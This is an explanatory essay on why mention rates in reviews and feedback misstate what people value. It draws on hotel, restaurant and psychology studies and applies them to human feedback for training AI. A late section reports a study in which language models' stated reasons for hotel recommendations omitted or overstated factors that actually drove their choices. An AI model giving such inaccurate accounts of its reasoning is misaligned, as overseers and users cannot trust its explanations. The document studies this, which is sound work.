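How easily a hotel guest can comment on a dimension depends on four things. First, she has to be able to observe it, which rules out the kitchen, since she never sees it. Second, she has to know what counts as good. A notice that rooms average 45 decibels means little to her if she doesn't know what other hotels average. Third, she needs words for it, and the price is easier to describe than the atmosphere of the lobby. Finally, she may want a verdict she can defend. If she suspects that the receptionist was rude to her because of her accent but can't prove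 it, she may leave that out of her review.

### What people can observe

Farronato and Zervas (2024), in *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, compared Yelp reviews of New York restaurants with the city's unannounced health inspections, which check for more than 100 kinds of violation. For each of the 20 most common violations, they used a program to identify words that became more frequent in reviews during the three months before an inspector found the violation. They then used those words to predict violations at other restaurants.

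Accuracy is the chance that the program assigns a higher risk to a restaurant with the violation than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows how much accuracy improved when the program had the Yelp reviews and ratings in addition to the hygiene grade on the restaurant's door.

| Violation | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Hot food not hot enough | 0.13 |
| Contaminated or spoiled food | 0.10 |
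| Live roaches | 0.08 |
| Supervisor has no food protection certificate | 0.07 |
| Cold food not cold enough | 0.07 |
| Badly built surfaces that don't touch food | 0.02 |

Diners don't measure the temperature of their food, but they notice when they feel ill, and words such as "nauseous" and "poison" predicted food at unsafe temperatures. "Roach" and "filth" predicted roaches. The words that predicted badly built surfaces were general complaints, such as "incompetent" and "disrespect".

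The missing certificate is an exception, since diners can't see it. Words that predicted it included "driver", "phone" and "delivery". Reviewers may have been describing badly run restaurants, which may also be more likely to lack a certificate. An analyst can sometimes learn about a dimension from reviews that never mention it.

The predictions were weak even for visible problems, with accuracy between 0.51 and 0.68, partly because inspections are an imperfect measure of hygiene. The study also measured how well reviews predict violations, not how often reviewers mention them. Diners probably care more about roaches than about how a restaurant built its shelves, so observability may not explain the whole pattern.

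Diners seem to care about hygiene when they learn about it. After a poor review with strong signs of bad hygiene, restaurants were 0.6 percentage points less likely to sell out on the booking site OpenTable, where the average chance of selling out was about 19 percent. Farronato and Zervas attribute about half of this drop to the hygiene information in the reviews. Restaurants that were more visible on Yelp also had fewer violations of the kinds that reviews reveal. If owners fix what diners can see, complaints about those problems will become rarer even though diners care about them as much as before.

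### Knowing what counts as good

A guest may observe a dimension clearly and still not know how to judge it. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors looking for a used music dictionary. Some students saw two dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each. Others saw only one of the two. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices.

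| Dictionary | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Few students would know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore seem to have judged it mainly by its cover. Those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, and they offered more for it. The change in the price gap between the two conditions was highly significant, but the $4 gap between the groups who saw only one dictionary was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.1). The experiment is therefore good evidence that the number of entries matters less when people see only one dictionary, but weaker evidence that they then favour the smaller one.

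In a second experiment, Hsee measured evaluability directly. Students set salaries for two programmers, one with a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 who had written 10 programs in a language called KY, and one with an average of 3.0 who had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate also rated, from 1 to 4, how clear an idea they had of how good the grade or the experience was. Grades scored 3.7 and experience 2.1. Students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one about $2,000 more, while students who saw only one offered about $5,900 more if it was the candidate with better grades.

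Neither experiment rules out that the students cared about different things in the two conditions. In a third experiment, Hsee therefore changed how easy a dimension was to judge. The students priced two CD players that differed in capacity and in distortion, a technical measure of sound quality. Half of them read one extra sentence, which gave the best and worst distortion levels on the market.

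| Condition | Better sound, holds 5 CDs | Worse sound, holds 20 CDs |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| No range given, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw only one player offered $44 more for the one with greater capacity when they weren't given the range, and $45 more for the one with better sound when they were, a change of $89. Among students who saw both players, the range increased the price gap by only $12. If the range had also made sound quality seem more important, rather than just easier to judge, it should have had a similar effect on both groups.

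In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) show how large such effects can be. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score in a foreign exam. All the students learned that the exam was a good measure of potential and that higher scores were better, but they differed in what else they knew about the scores.

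| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The range was 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

From the lowest exam score to the highest, ratings rose by 0.7 points among students who knew nothing more and by 5.3 points among those who knew the range. An analyst who derived weights from these ratings would conclude that the second group gave the exam seven times as much weight, though nobody had told that group the exam was more important.

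Evaluability depends on both the dimension and what the person knows about it. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room abroad costs $50 a night. She knows what $50 is, but if she doesn't know local prices, she can't tell whether the room is cheap. Local guests might comment on the price more often than she does, even if they don't care about it more.

Later studies have mostly supported the effect. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but people who saw both sets preferred the larger. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated experiments from that article and call the result a mostly successful replication. According to a SIPS conference talk on the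 work, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the preference for the lesser option seen alone was 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations in three experiments with 403 participants, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally. Support was weaker for the less surprising finding that people prefer the larger option when they see both. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Studies published in the 1990s*, lists none of the 1996 experiments themselves.

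### Having words for it

A guest can also know that she likes something without being able to say why. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about an unrelated topic. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 for those who hadn't explained their tastes and 0.11 for those who had.

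The researchers think that people who look for reasons settle on ones that are easy to say and sound plausible. A student may write that a jam is too chunky, though its texture had little to do with her first reaction, and then lower her rating to match. If guests do the same when they write reviews, writing a review changes the weights the analyst wants to measure.

In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Evaluating everything seemed to make the courses look more alike. This might help explain why TripAdvisor users who rated more dimensions gave less extreme overall ratings in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A hotel that makes guests rate every dimension would avoid blanks but might change the overall scores.

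People don't have to share an expert's taste in jam, so a lower correlation doesn't prove that the students judged badly. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, tested whether people were later happy with their choices. They let 43 women choose a free poster from two paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous pictures. Of those who hadn't analysed their reasons, 95 percent chose a painting, compared with 64 percent of those who had. About three and a half weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied on average. This fits the idea that they chose by features that were easy to describe, then returned to their usual tastes.

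In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks offer other explanations for the jam result. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have confused the jams or forgotten details. In an early version, five students explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the matter. The students' ratings also matched their written reasons closely, perhaps because they wanted to appear consistent.

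That close match is a problem for anyone who checks comments against star ratings. If writing about the small bathroom leads a guest to take off a star, the comment and the rating will agree, but the bathroom may have mattered little to her before she started writing. A rating she gave before writing would be a better test.

The jam and poster experiments were small and came from the same research group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A related claim, that people make better complex decisions when distracted from thinking about them, is poorly supported. In a study of almost 400 people that Newell and Shanks describe, about 60 percent chose the best option whether or not they had thought about it. But that study tested distraction, so it doesn't show that giving reasons is harmless.

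The effect also seems to depend on knowledge. Wilson and colleagues report an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after giving reasons, while knowledgeable people didn't. Regular travellers may similarly have words for what they like about a hotel. The effect may also be smaller when the options are described by named features. Morris and colleagues described homes this way, and their participants reported their weights accurately, whereas the jams came without named features.

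### Being able to defend the verdict

There is less evidence on whether people avoid verdicts they would find hard to defend. The poster experiment doesn't provide much, because the women expected their written reasons to stay private and chose a poster while nobody was watching. They had little need to justify their choice to anyone, so their preferences probably changed because they tried to put their reasons into words.

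In a more relevant 1993 study by Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, which Hsee discusses, people said how much they would pay for cleaner air in Denver and for a better video recorder. They offered more for the air when they considered the two together, but more for the recorder when they considered each separately. Hsee suggests that a better recorder is harder to justify, and that people feel this more when the comparison makes it clear what they ought to do. This is plausible, but it was only one possible explanation.

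Irwin and colleagues had a different explanation, the prominence effect. In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic argued that the dimension people consider most important counts for more when they choose than when they do a task called matching. In matching, the researcher leaves out one value for an option, and people fill in the value that would make two options equally good.

Suppose hotel A scores 8 for quiet and 5 for breakfast, and hotel B scores 6 for quiet. A guest who considers quiet more important says that B would need a breakfast score of 8 to be as good as A. If B's breakfast scores 9, she should choose B. But many people in her position would choose A, because it is better on the dimension that matters most to them. Choosing the quieter hotel is also easy to defend.

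The effect complicates the comparison between comments and choices. Her choices would give quiet more weight than matching would. If she also mentions quiet because it is a respectable reason, her comments and choices will agree more closely with each other than with the trade-offs she would accept after careful thought.

Prominence can't account for all of Hsee's results. In an experiment with televisions, one set scored 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, while the other scored 40 and 18. When students didn't know what the numbers meant, they tended to value the clearer set more, whether they saw one set or both. After the researcher explained that the warranty score was a number of months, students who saw both sets still preferred the clearer one, but those who saw only one offered somewhat more for the set with the longer warranty. The explanation made the warranty easier to judge,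 and there is no obvious reason it would have changed which dimension was more important.

People might also select the features that support whatever answer the question asks for. A 1993 study by Shafir seemed to show this. People often picked an option with both very good and very bad features, whether they were asked which option to choose or which to reject, as if they looked for merits in the first case and faults in the second. But *Accentuation and compatibility*, a replication with 1,026 people, found similar results in only two of its eight problems, opposite results in two and no effect in four. An analyst should therefore be cautious about assuming that guests will mention different dimensions when a form asks why they would recommend a hotel than when it asks why they wouldn't.

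### What comes to mind and what seems relevant

A dimension that is easy to judge still has to come to mind. In 1988, Jack Feldman and John Lynch proposed that when people make judgements from memory, whether they use a piece of information depends on its accessibility (how readily it comes to mind compared with other information) and its diagnosticity (how relevant and valid they think it is for the question).

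Weingarten and Hutchinson, in *The Effect of Salience on Valuation*, illustrate the model with a survey in which a respondent judges how dishonest politicians are and then how dishonest Bob Dole is. Her first answer is fresh in her mind, so she considers whether it applies to Dole. If several pages separate the questions, she may not think of it, no matter how relevant she would have found it.

In this version of the model, a dimension's influence is its accessibility multiplied by its diagnosticity. Suppose that for one guest, fire safety has a diagnosticity of 0.5 and an accessibility of 0.1, while breakfast has a diagnosticity of 0.2 and an accessibility of 0.8. Breakfast then has an influence of 0.16 and fire safety only 0.05, although she would call fire safety more relevant if asked.

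Weingarten and Hutchinson also argue that accessibility and weight affect each other. People tend to remember important information first, so a dimension may come to mind partly because it has a lot of weight. To test whether accessibility also affects weight, they asked people how much they would pay for products such as cars, each described by four attributes. They made some attributes more noticeable, for example by showing pairs of products that differed in only one attribute. The more noticeable attributes received higher derived values, and attributes at the top or bottom of a description received higher values than those in the middle. Therefore, even a conjoint experiment, which shows people every attribute, doesn't fully remove the effect of accessibility.

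People with settled opinions seem harder to influence. Weingarten and Hutchinson cite a study of election surveys in which earlier questions had less effect on the answers of people with existing attitudes. Someone who has chosen hotels for quiet for twenty years will probably think of noise regardless of the previous question on the form.

### When silence is accurate about the judgement

A dimension that is hard to judge has less influence on the overall judgement, so an analyst can't assume that ease affects only the comments. Suppose a booking site states how much energy each hotel uses per guest. A guest cares about the climate but doesn't know whether the number is high, so the number doesn't affect her rating and she doesn't mention it in her review.

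Her silence accurately reflects what drove her judgement. The students who saw one dictionary seem to have priced it mainly by its cover, so a student who mentioned only the cover would have explained her price fairly well. A hotel should give energy use a low weight when predicting the ratings of guests who see one energy figure on its own.

But her silence is misleading about what she values. If the site added that most hotels use two to five times as much, she might be delighted and say so. Her concern for the climate would be the same, but she would know how to apply it.

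The mention formula shows why an analyst can't solve this by correcting for the effort of writing a comment. Suppose a dimension has a weight of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.3, and the other terms are those of an easy dimension in the earlier example. The chance of a mention is then 88 percent. If the dimension is hard to judge, its influence might fall to a seventh of its previous value, as in the exam study, while the effort term rises from 2 to 4. The chance would then be 7 percent. Correcting the effort term alone would raise it to only 36 percent, because most of the loss comes from the smaller influence.

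People may not always reveal their values more accurately when they compare options than when they judge each one alone. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) discusses examples collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In one, people who see only one package of baseball cards value 10 good cards more highly than 10 good cards plus 3 poor ones, but people who see both packages prefer the larger one. Comparison is surely the better guide here, since nobody is worse off for owning three extra cards. In another, people who judge political candidates separately rate one who would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record above one who would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and people who compare the two prefer the second. Comparing the candidates makes the number of jobs meaningful, but it may also lead voters to give too little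 thought to character.

Comparison can also exaggerate a dimension. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often compare options when they choose but experience only one of them afterwards. A guest who hears two sound systems one after the other may pay extra for a difference she would never notice in her room. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. According to FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, people overestimated the difference in happiness when they compared scenarios such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book, but not when the scenarios differed in kind.

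The right interpretation for a dimension depends partly on whether that dimension affects the guest even when she can't judge it. If she can't hear the difference between two sound systems, ignoring it does her no harm, and a low weight describes her interests well. But bad wiring can hurt her whether or not she knows about it, so her silence about fire safety is a poor guide to what she would want from a hotel, even if it accurately reflects how she reached her rating.

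### Signs that ease is at work

An analyst can look for signs of ease in her own data, most simply by borrowing Hsee's question and asking guests how clear an idea they have of how good a hotel's noise level or energy use is. If guests mention the dimensions that score high on this question more often, even after she allows for the dimensions' stated weights, ease is probably part of the reason.

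She can also check how much guests agree. Hsee and colleagues expect people who know nothing about a scale to rate a value as neutral on average but to differ widely. If guests agree most on the dimensions they comment on most, they may be commenting on what they can judge. She should compare guests who had similar rooms, because guests at the front and back of a hotel will disagree about the noise even if it is easy to judge.

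Speed is a more ambiguous sign of ease. If guests rate the bed in two seconds and the air quality in ten, the bed is probably easier to judge. But people may also answer quickly about things they care about and have often considered. Speed is stronger evidence of ease if guests who say they don't care much about beds still rate them quickly and mention them often.

Expertise helps to show whether people mention a dimension because they value it or because they find it easy to judge, provided that the expertise affects only certain dimensions. Acoustic engineers might mention sound insulation more often than other guests do, but price equally often. The engineers might also care more about insulation, so the analyst should compare engineers and other guests who say it matters equally to them. Ease of judgement may also explain why the reviews that Roelen-Blasberg and colleagues studied were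 a better guide to importance for products that buyers can judge without using them.

The most convincing sign that ease of judgement affects what guests mention is a rise in mentions when they receive a reference level. A hotel could tell all its guests how many decibels their rooms measured, and tell a random half what range is normal for the city. If that half mention noise more often, the weight they give to quiet can't explain the difference, because they were chosen at random.

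The range might also work as a reminder, but the pattern of comments would help show whether it did. In the exam study, knowing the range lowered the rating of the worst score by 2.1 points and raised that of the best by 2.5, but changed the ratings of the two middle scores by only about 1 point each. So if the range makes noise easier to judge, comments should increase most among guests in the loudest rooms, who would complain more, and the quietest rooms, who would give more praise. A reminder alone would be more likely to increase comments from guests in ordinary rooms too.

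## Feedback on AI systems and the reasons AI systems give

A chatbot user can tell at once whether an answer is polite, but often can't tell whether it is true. This matters because developers use people's judgements of answers to train their models. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

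A choice between two answers doesn't show why the annotator made it, so some developers also let annotators write comments or rate separate dimensions, such as accuracy and tone. If most comments are about tone, a developer may mistakenly conclude that users care more about tone than accuracy and train the chatbot accordingly. A hotel analyst who makes the same mistake about breakfast produces a misleading report, but the developer's mistake may change the answers that every user gets.

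### Stated importance and later ratings

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what people said they valued in AI answers and how they later judged particular answers. In a survey, 1,500 participants from 75 countries used a slider to rate how important it was that an AI model be factual, fluent, creative, safe and so on. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 different models, on topics they chose. At the start of each conversation, they scored up to four answers from different models, and the highest-scoring model continued the conversation.

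Participants then rated that model's first answer on the same dimensions and rated how important each dimension had been to their choice. They could select "N/A" for irrelevant dimensions.

In the survey, factuality, fluency and helpfulness had average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. People disagreed much more about how important it was for an AI to reflect their own values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The survey answers correlated only weakly with the two later ratings, which correlated strongly with each other except on safety.

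Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlations. The later ratings were also bunched near 100, which leaves little variation for the survey answers to predict. The questions differed too, so someone who cares a great deal about factuality may truthfully say it played no part in her choice among four poems. A halo effect could explain why the two later ratings correlated strongly.

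Participants reported all three of these ratings directly, so none is a derived weight. An analyst could derive weights from the scores participants gave to competing answers, but only for dimensions on which the answers differed. Kirk and colleagues told the models to write no more than 50 words, partly to stop length from swaying people, so an analyst can't use their data to measure how much participants value a thorough answer.

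How often people choose "N/A" is closer to a mention rate. An analyst could check whether people who had called safety important were later less likely to mark it irrelevant. She would have to compare conversations about similar topics, since almost anyone might select "N/A" for safety after asking for a poem. Participants also described their ideal AI in their own words before seeing the sliders' results in any conversation. Common themes included professionalism and humanness, neither of which had its own slider. Few datasets link people's profiles to their judgements like this. *PRISM-X* (2026) reuses PRISM to study how to adapt models to individual users.

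### Written reasons and derived weights

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, compared annotators' written reasons with dimensions a program found in the answers. For each pair of answers, the program converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then learns 32 recurring differences, of which about four are present in any one pair. A language model describes each difference in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression estimates how much each difference changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant, which gives derived weights for dimensions that nobody had to list in advance.

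Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices. Movva and colleagues had a language model check 5,000 of these explanations against the four differences the program had found in each case. The model classified 60.4 percent of the explanations as mentioning at least one of the four, compared with 33.3 percent for four differences picked at random from those that were absent.

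This is good evidence that annotators' reasons often refer to real differences between the answers. It is much weaker evidence that annotators mention the dimensions with the most weight, because the program picked the four differences by how strongly they were present, not by how much they affected choices. The check also ignored direction. If an annotator praised an answer for its list, her explanation would match a difference described as "doesn't use lists". A more direct test would measure how often annotators mention a dimension when the answers differ on it, and compare that rate with the dimension's derived weight. There is plenty of variation to explain, since the number of matching explanations ranged from 32 for some differences to 866 for others.

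The derived weights can mislead too. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75 percent of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's question. One user asked what to wear to a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. The negative weight describes how annotators judged such answers, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to the environment. A comment like "this didn't answer my question" would have been more informative than the regression.

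The weights also depend on which responses people compare. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction to discuss their values. PRISM's responses came from many models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would answer at all. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model told to write four with diverse values, and they differed more in content. The weights derived from the two datasets therefore cover partly different dimensions.

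Averages hide disagreements here as well. On average, annotators in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs.

Another method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), uses a language model to examine pairs of answers and propose written principles that would explain people's choices between them. Movva and colleagues tested 50 candidate dimensions from each method and found that 43 of their own and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted choices, though Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find broader principles. A principle such as "answer the question directly" is a summary of derived weights, and the annotators may never have thought of it, even if it reads like something one of them wrote.

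### The choice of feedback as evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to interpret feedback. They treat anything a person does to guide a robot as a choice among the things she could have done, so the instructions she didn't give are also evidence of what she wants. For example, a robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but if she had wanted it to stand still, she would probably have said so.

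In a simple version of their model, the probability that she gives feedback c is

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) ÷ Σ exp(β·r(c′))

Here r(c) is how much she values the behaviour that the feedback would lead to, and the sum covers every kind of feedback c′ she could have given. β measures how reliably she picks the best one, and if β is 0 she picks at random. The robot starts with a probability for each set of values she might have and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing her choice.

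The same reasoning can apply to comments on a chatbot's answer. Suppose a user can comment on either tone or accuracy, and the developer will improve whichever she mentions. The developer thinks the user is equally likely to give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and tone a weight of 0.2, or the reverse. Either could improve by 0.5, and β is 10.

If accuracy matters more to her, a comment on accuracy is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and a comment on tone is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The chance that she comments on tone is then e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e³), or 12 percent. If tone matters more to her, the chance is 88 percent. So when she comments on tone, the probability that tone matters more to her rises from 50 percent to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.12), or 88 percent.

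The table shows how this conclusion changes with the developer's other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of a comment on tone if accuracy matters more | Chance if tone matters more | Probability that tone matters more, after the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can improve by 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Accuracy can improve by only 0.1 | 60% | 94% | 61% |
| Both can improve by 0.5, but only one user in five can judge accuracy | 82% | 98% | 54% |

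In the last row, users who can't judge accuracy always comment on tone, so a comment on tone is almost no evidence of the user's priorities. But only users who can judge accuracy would comment on it, so a comment on accuracy would raise the probability that the user cares more about accuracy than tone to 88 percent, the same as if everyone could judge it. When a dimension is hard to judge, a comment on it can therefore be strong evidence that the user values it, even though the lack of a comment is only weak evidence that they don't. This assumes that users who care more about accuracy are no better at judging it.

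Jeon and colleagues also apply their model to the type of feedback a person chooses. In a simulation, a robot moved through a grid containing lava, and a simulated person could either push it onto another path or switch it off. When every possible push led through lava, she usually switched it off. A robot that took into account her option to push it became more certain that lava was bad. When she pushed the robot even though she could have switched it off, it learned that reaching the goal was important.

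The researchers then tested what happens when this assumption is wrong. If the simulated person chose the type of feedback at random, a robot that treated her choice as informative was badly wrong about what she wanted. If she chose with at least moderate care, the robot did well even when it misjudged how careful she was. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose their feedback poorly. They also point out that people may avoid a type of feedback because it takes more effort, which corresponds to the cost term in the mention formula.

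The people in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how deliberately real users choose what to comment on. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded from their Yelp study that importance doesn't determine what reviewers write about, which is a reason to be careful about inferring users' priorities from their comments.

### Treating unmentioned dimensions as irrelevant

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats a person's not mentioning a feature as evidence that it doesn't matter. In the main example, a person chooses between two mushrooms and names the features that decided it. The program assumes that the features she left out were irrelevant to this choice, so it swaps them between the two mushrooms and assumes that she would still make the same choice.

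Suppose a person prefers a tall green mushroom to a short red one and says colour is the reason. The program adds an invented comparison in which she prefers a short green mushroom to a tall red one. A reward model trained on both comparisons will learn to give height a weight near zero. Now suppose there are six features, and she mentions two while the mushrooms differ on the other four. There are 15 ways to swap some or all of those four, so one real answer yields 15 invented ones.

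In simulations, this method learned people's preferences from fewer comparisons than the standard one, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better with descriptions of flight preferences written by real people. Peng and colleagues then tested three kinds of question on 36 people, 12 for each kind. The results resembled those of the simulations, and people who described the important features didn't take significantly longer than people who only chose between mushrooms.

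However, the researchers gave participants a scoring rule, taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, and asked them to choose by that score rather than by their own tastes. Participants therefore knew the exact weights and could judge every feature. The study shows that the method saves data when people leave out only irrelevant features, but it can't show how often people do that when they have to work out their own priorities.

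The method would be riskier for chatbot answers. Suppose a user prefers answer A because it is clearer, and doesn't notice that answer B contains a factual error. The program would generate a comparison in which A contains the error and B doesn't, and still mark A as her preference. That might be correct, since she could miss the error again. But a reward model trained on such comparisons would learn that accuracy doesn't matter to her, which is probably false.

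Peng and colleagues chose the more cautious of two versions of their method, which only swaps features between the two options that the person saw. The other version would let an unmentioned feature take any value. Under the cautious version, if both answers were accurate, there would be nothing to swap and the program would learn nothing false. This protects dimensions that people take for granted because the options are equally good on them, like fire safety in most hotels, but not dimensions on which the options differ in ways people can't judge. A developer could reduce that risk by asking users which dimensions they felt able to judge and swapping only those. Peng and colleagues also warn that swapping a single feature between two pieces of text can be hard.

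### Values as what people attend to

All these methods treat attention and comments as evidence of the weights. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) instead starts by defining values. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want one that is intimate and open that evening. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something she cherishes.

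They prefer to define values by criteria rather than single words, because criteria are more specific. Klingefjord (2024) argued in the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* that two people may mean quite different things by "freedom". One participant, considering how a chatbot should advise a woman about abortion, gave the criterion of whether the chatbot could help her find actions that affirm her autonomy.

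On this view, a value is much like a policy about what to pay attention to when choosing. That seems to remove the need for any inference. If a guest looks for quiet whenever she chooses a hotel, and quiet matters to her for its own sake, then looking for quiet is part of valuing it.

An analyst who has only a person's comments has to infer what that person looked for. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier project, in which people proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. One popular rule was "The AI should be fun", and they ask whether everyone who voted for it had the same value in mind, or any particular value at all. In their own method, a chatbot interviews people about what they consider important in a specific situation. People can clarify what they mean, but the result is still a self-report.

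It is also unclear which choices count. A guest's values more plausibly include what she would attend to if the hotels differed, not only what she attends to in one choice. Otherwise, she would stop valuing safety whenever all the hotels were equally safe. An analyst would have to vary the hotels to find out what else she would attend to, as in a conjoint experiment.

A list of criteria also doesn't show how much each one matters. Two people may both look for honesty and kindness in an answer but disagree about which should win when a kind answer would be slightly misleading. Klingefjord and colleagues handle conflicts by asking participants which of two values is wiser in a given situation. The answers rank values for the group but don't show how much honesty anyone would give up for kindness. The definition also leaves out instrumental criteria such as price and parking, which make up much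 of what people consider when they book a hotel.

So the definition replaces the problem of finding weights with a different one, but it may still suit a developer who wants to know which considerations an answer should take into account. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the process. This suggests the interviews found considerations people endorse, though these may not be the ones that guide their choices.

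### Reasons from models that choose hotels

AI systems also give reasons for their own choices, and researchers can test these more thoroughly than people's reasons because a model can make thousands of choices. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, twelve language models each chose among five imaginary hotels 3,024 times and explained every choice in a sentence or two. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the hotels and their order on the list.

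| Dimension | Change in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating (4.7 instead of 3.9) | +31.6 | 35.7% |
| Price ($249 instead of $129) | −30.0 | 33.8% |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 | 13.1% |
| Number of reviews (2,100 instead of 45) | +8.3 | 9.4% |
| Position on the list (fifth instead of first) | −3.7 | 4.1% |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 | 2.0% |
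| Recent review | +1.6 | 1.7% |
| Manager replies to reviews | +0.1 | 0.1% |

The rank correlations between mentions and influence ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69. Because there were only eight dimensions, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the median falls short. As in any conjoint experiment, the shares also depend on the ranges the researchers picked.

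List position had a 4.1 percent share of influence but appeared in at most 0.7 percent of reasons. On average, listing a hotel first had the same effect as cutting its price by about $12 a night. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it raised the chance of a recommendation by about 26 percentage points. Being first on the list is a poor argument for a hotel, so a model that has learned to write persuasive recommendations would leave it out whether or not it affected the choice.

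One model mentioned brand in 55 percent of its reasons, although brand had only a 2.0 percent share of influence. But that share is an average over all twelve models, so this model may have responded to brand more than most. The researchers also counted mentions mainly by searching for keywords, which can't distinguish a reason from a description of the chosen hotel. And in a third of the trials, the traveller was on a business trip and asked for "convenience and reliability", which may have prompted the model to mention a well-known chain.

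The models had all the information in front of them and gave their reasons immediately, so they avoided some problems with human comments, such as having to remember a stay. Asking the models for a reason before the choice changed the estimated effects by at most 0.8 percentage points, whereas students who wrote down their reasons in the jam experiment changed their ratings considerably. The models' reasons still misrepresented some dimensions.

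Eight of the twelve models were old when the study appeared in June 2026, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several small open models. The other four were more recent Claude models. The averages mostly describe older systems, so current ones may explain their choices better or worse.

Assuming that a model's stated reasons show how much each factor affects its choices could be expensive. A hotel owner who read only the reasons of the model that kept mentioning brand might join a chain to get more recommendations. But across the twelve models, belonging to a chain hurt a hotel's chances of being recommended about as much as raising its price by $7 a night, while an environmental certificate helped as much as cutting the price by $46.

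## Designing a study that isolates the weight

Mention rates can't show how much people care about a dimension, because some dimensions are easier or more useful to comment on than others. A researcher can estimate this better by changing how well something performs on a dimension and measuring how many more people then mention that dimension. For example, if a chatbot's users mention tone in half of their comments and safety in 5 percent, the developer could vary tone and safety separately and compare the increases in mentions to get a better idea of which matters more to them.

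### Setting up the study

The researcher first decides what she means by importance and over what range she will measure it. Here she wants to know how much a given change in tone or safety affects a user's judgement of an answer. She sets the range for tone from openly rude to warm, and the range for safety from advice that could seriously injure someone to advice with every necessary warning. Without these ranges, a claim that safety has four times the weight of tone has no definite meaning.

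She then writes several versions of each answer and shows each participant one at random, choosing its tone separately from its safety, as in a conjoint experiment. Participants who see an unsafe answer then care about safety as much, on average, as those who see a safe one. Each change must affect only one dimension. For example, removing the warnings also shortens an answer, so she might replace them with harmless text of the same length.

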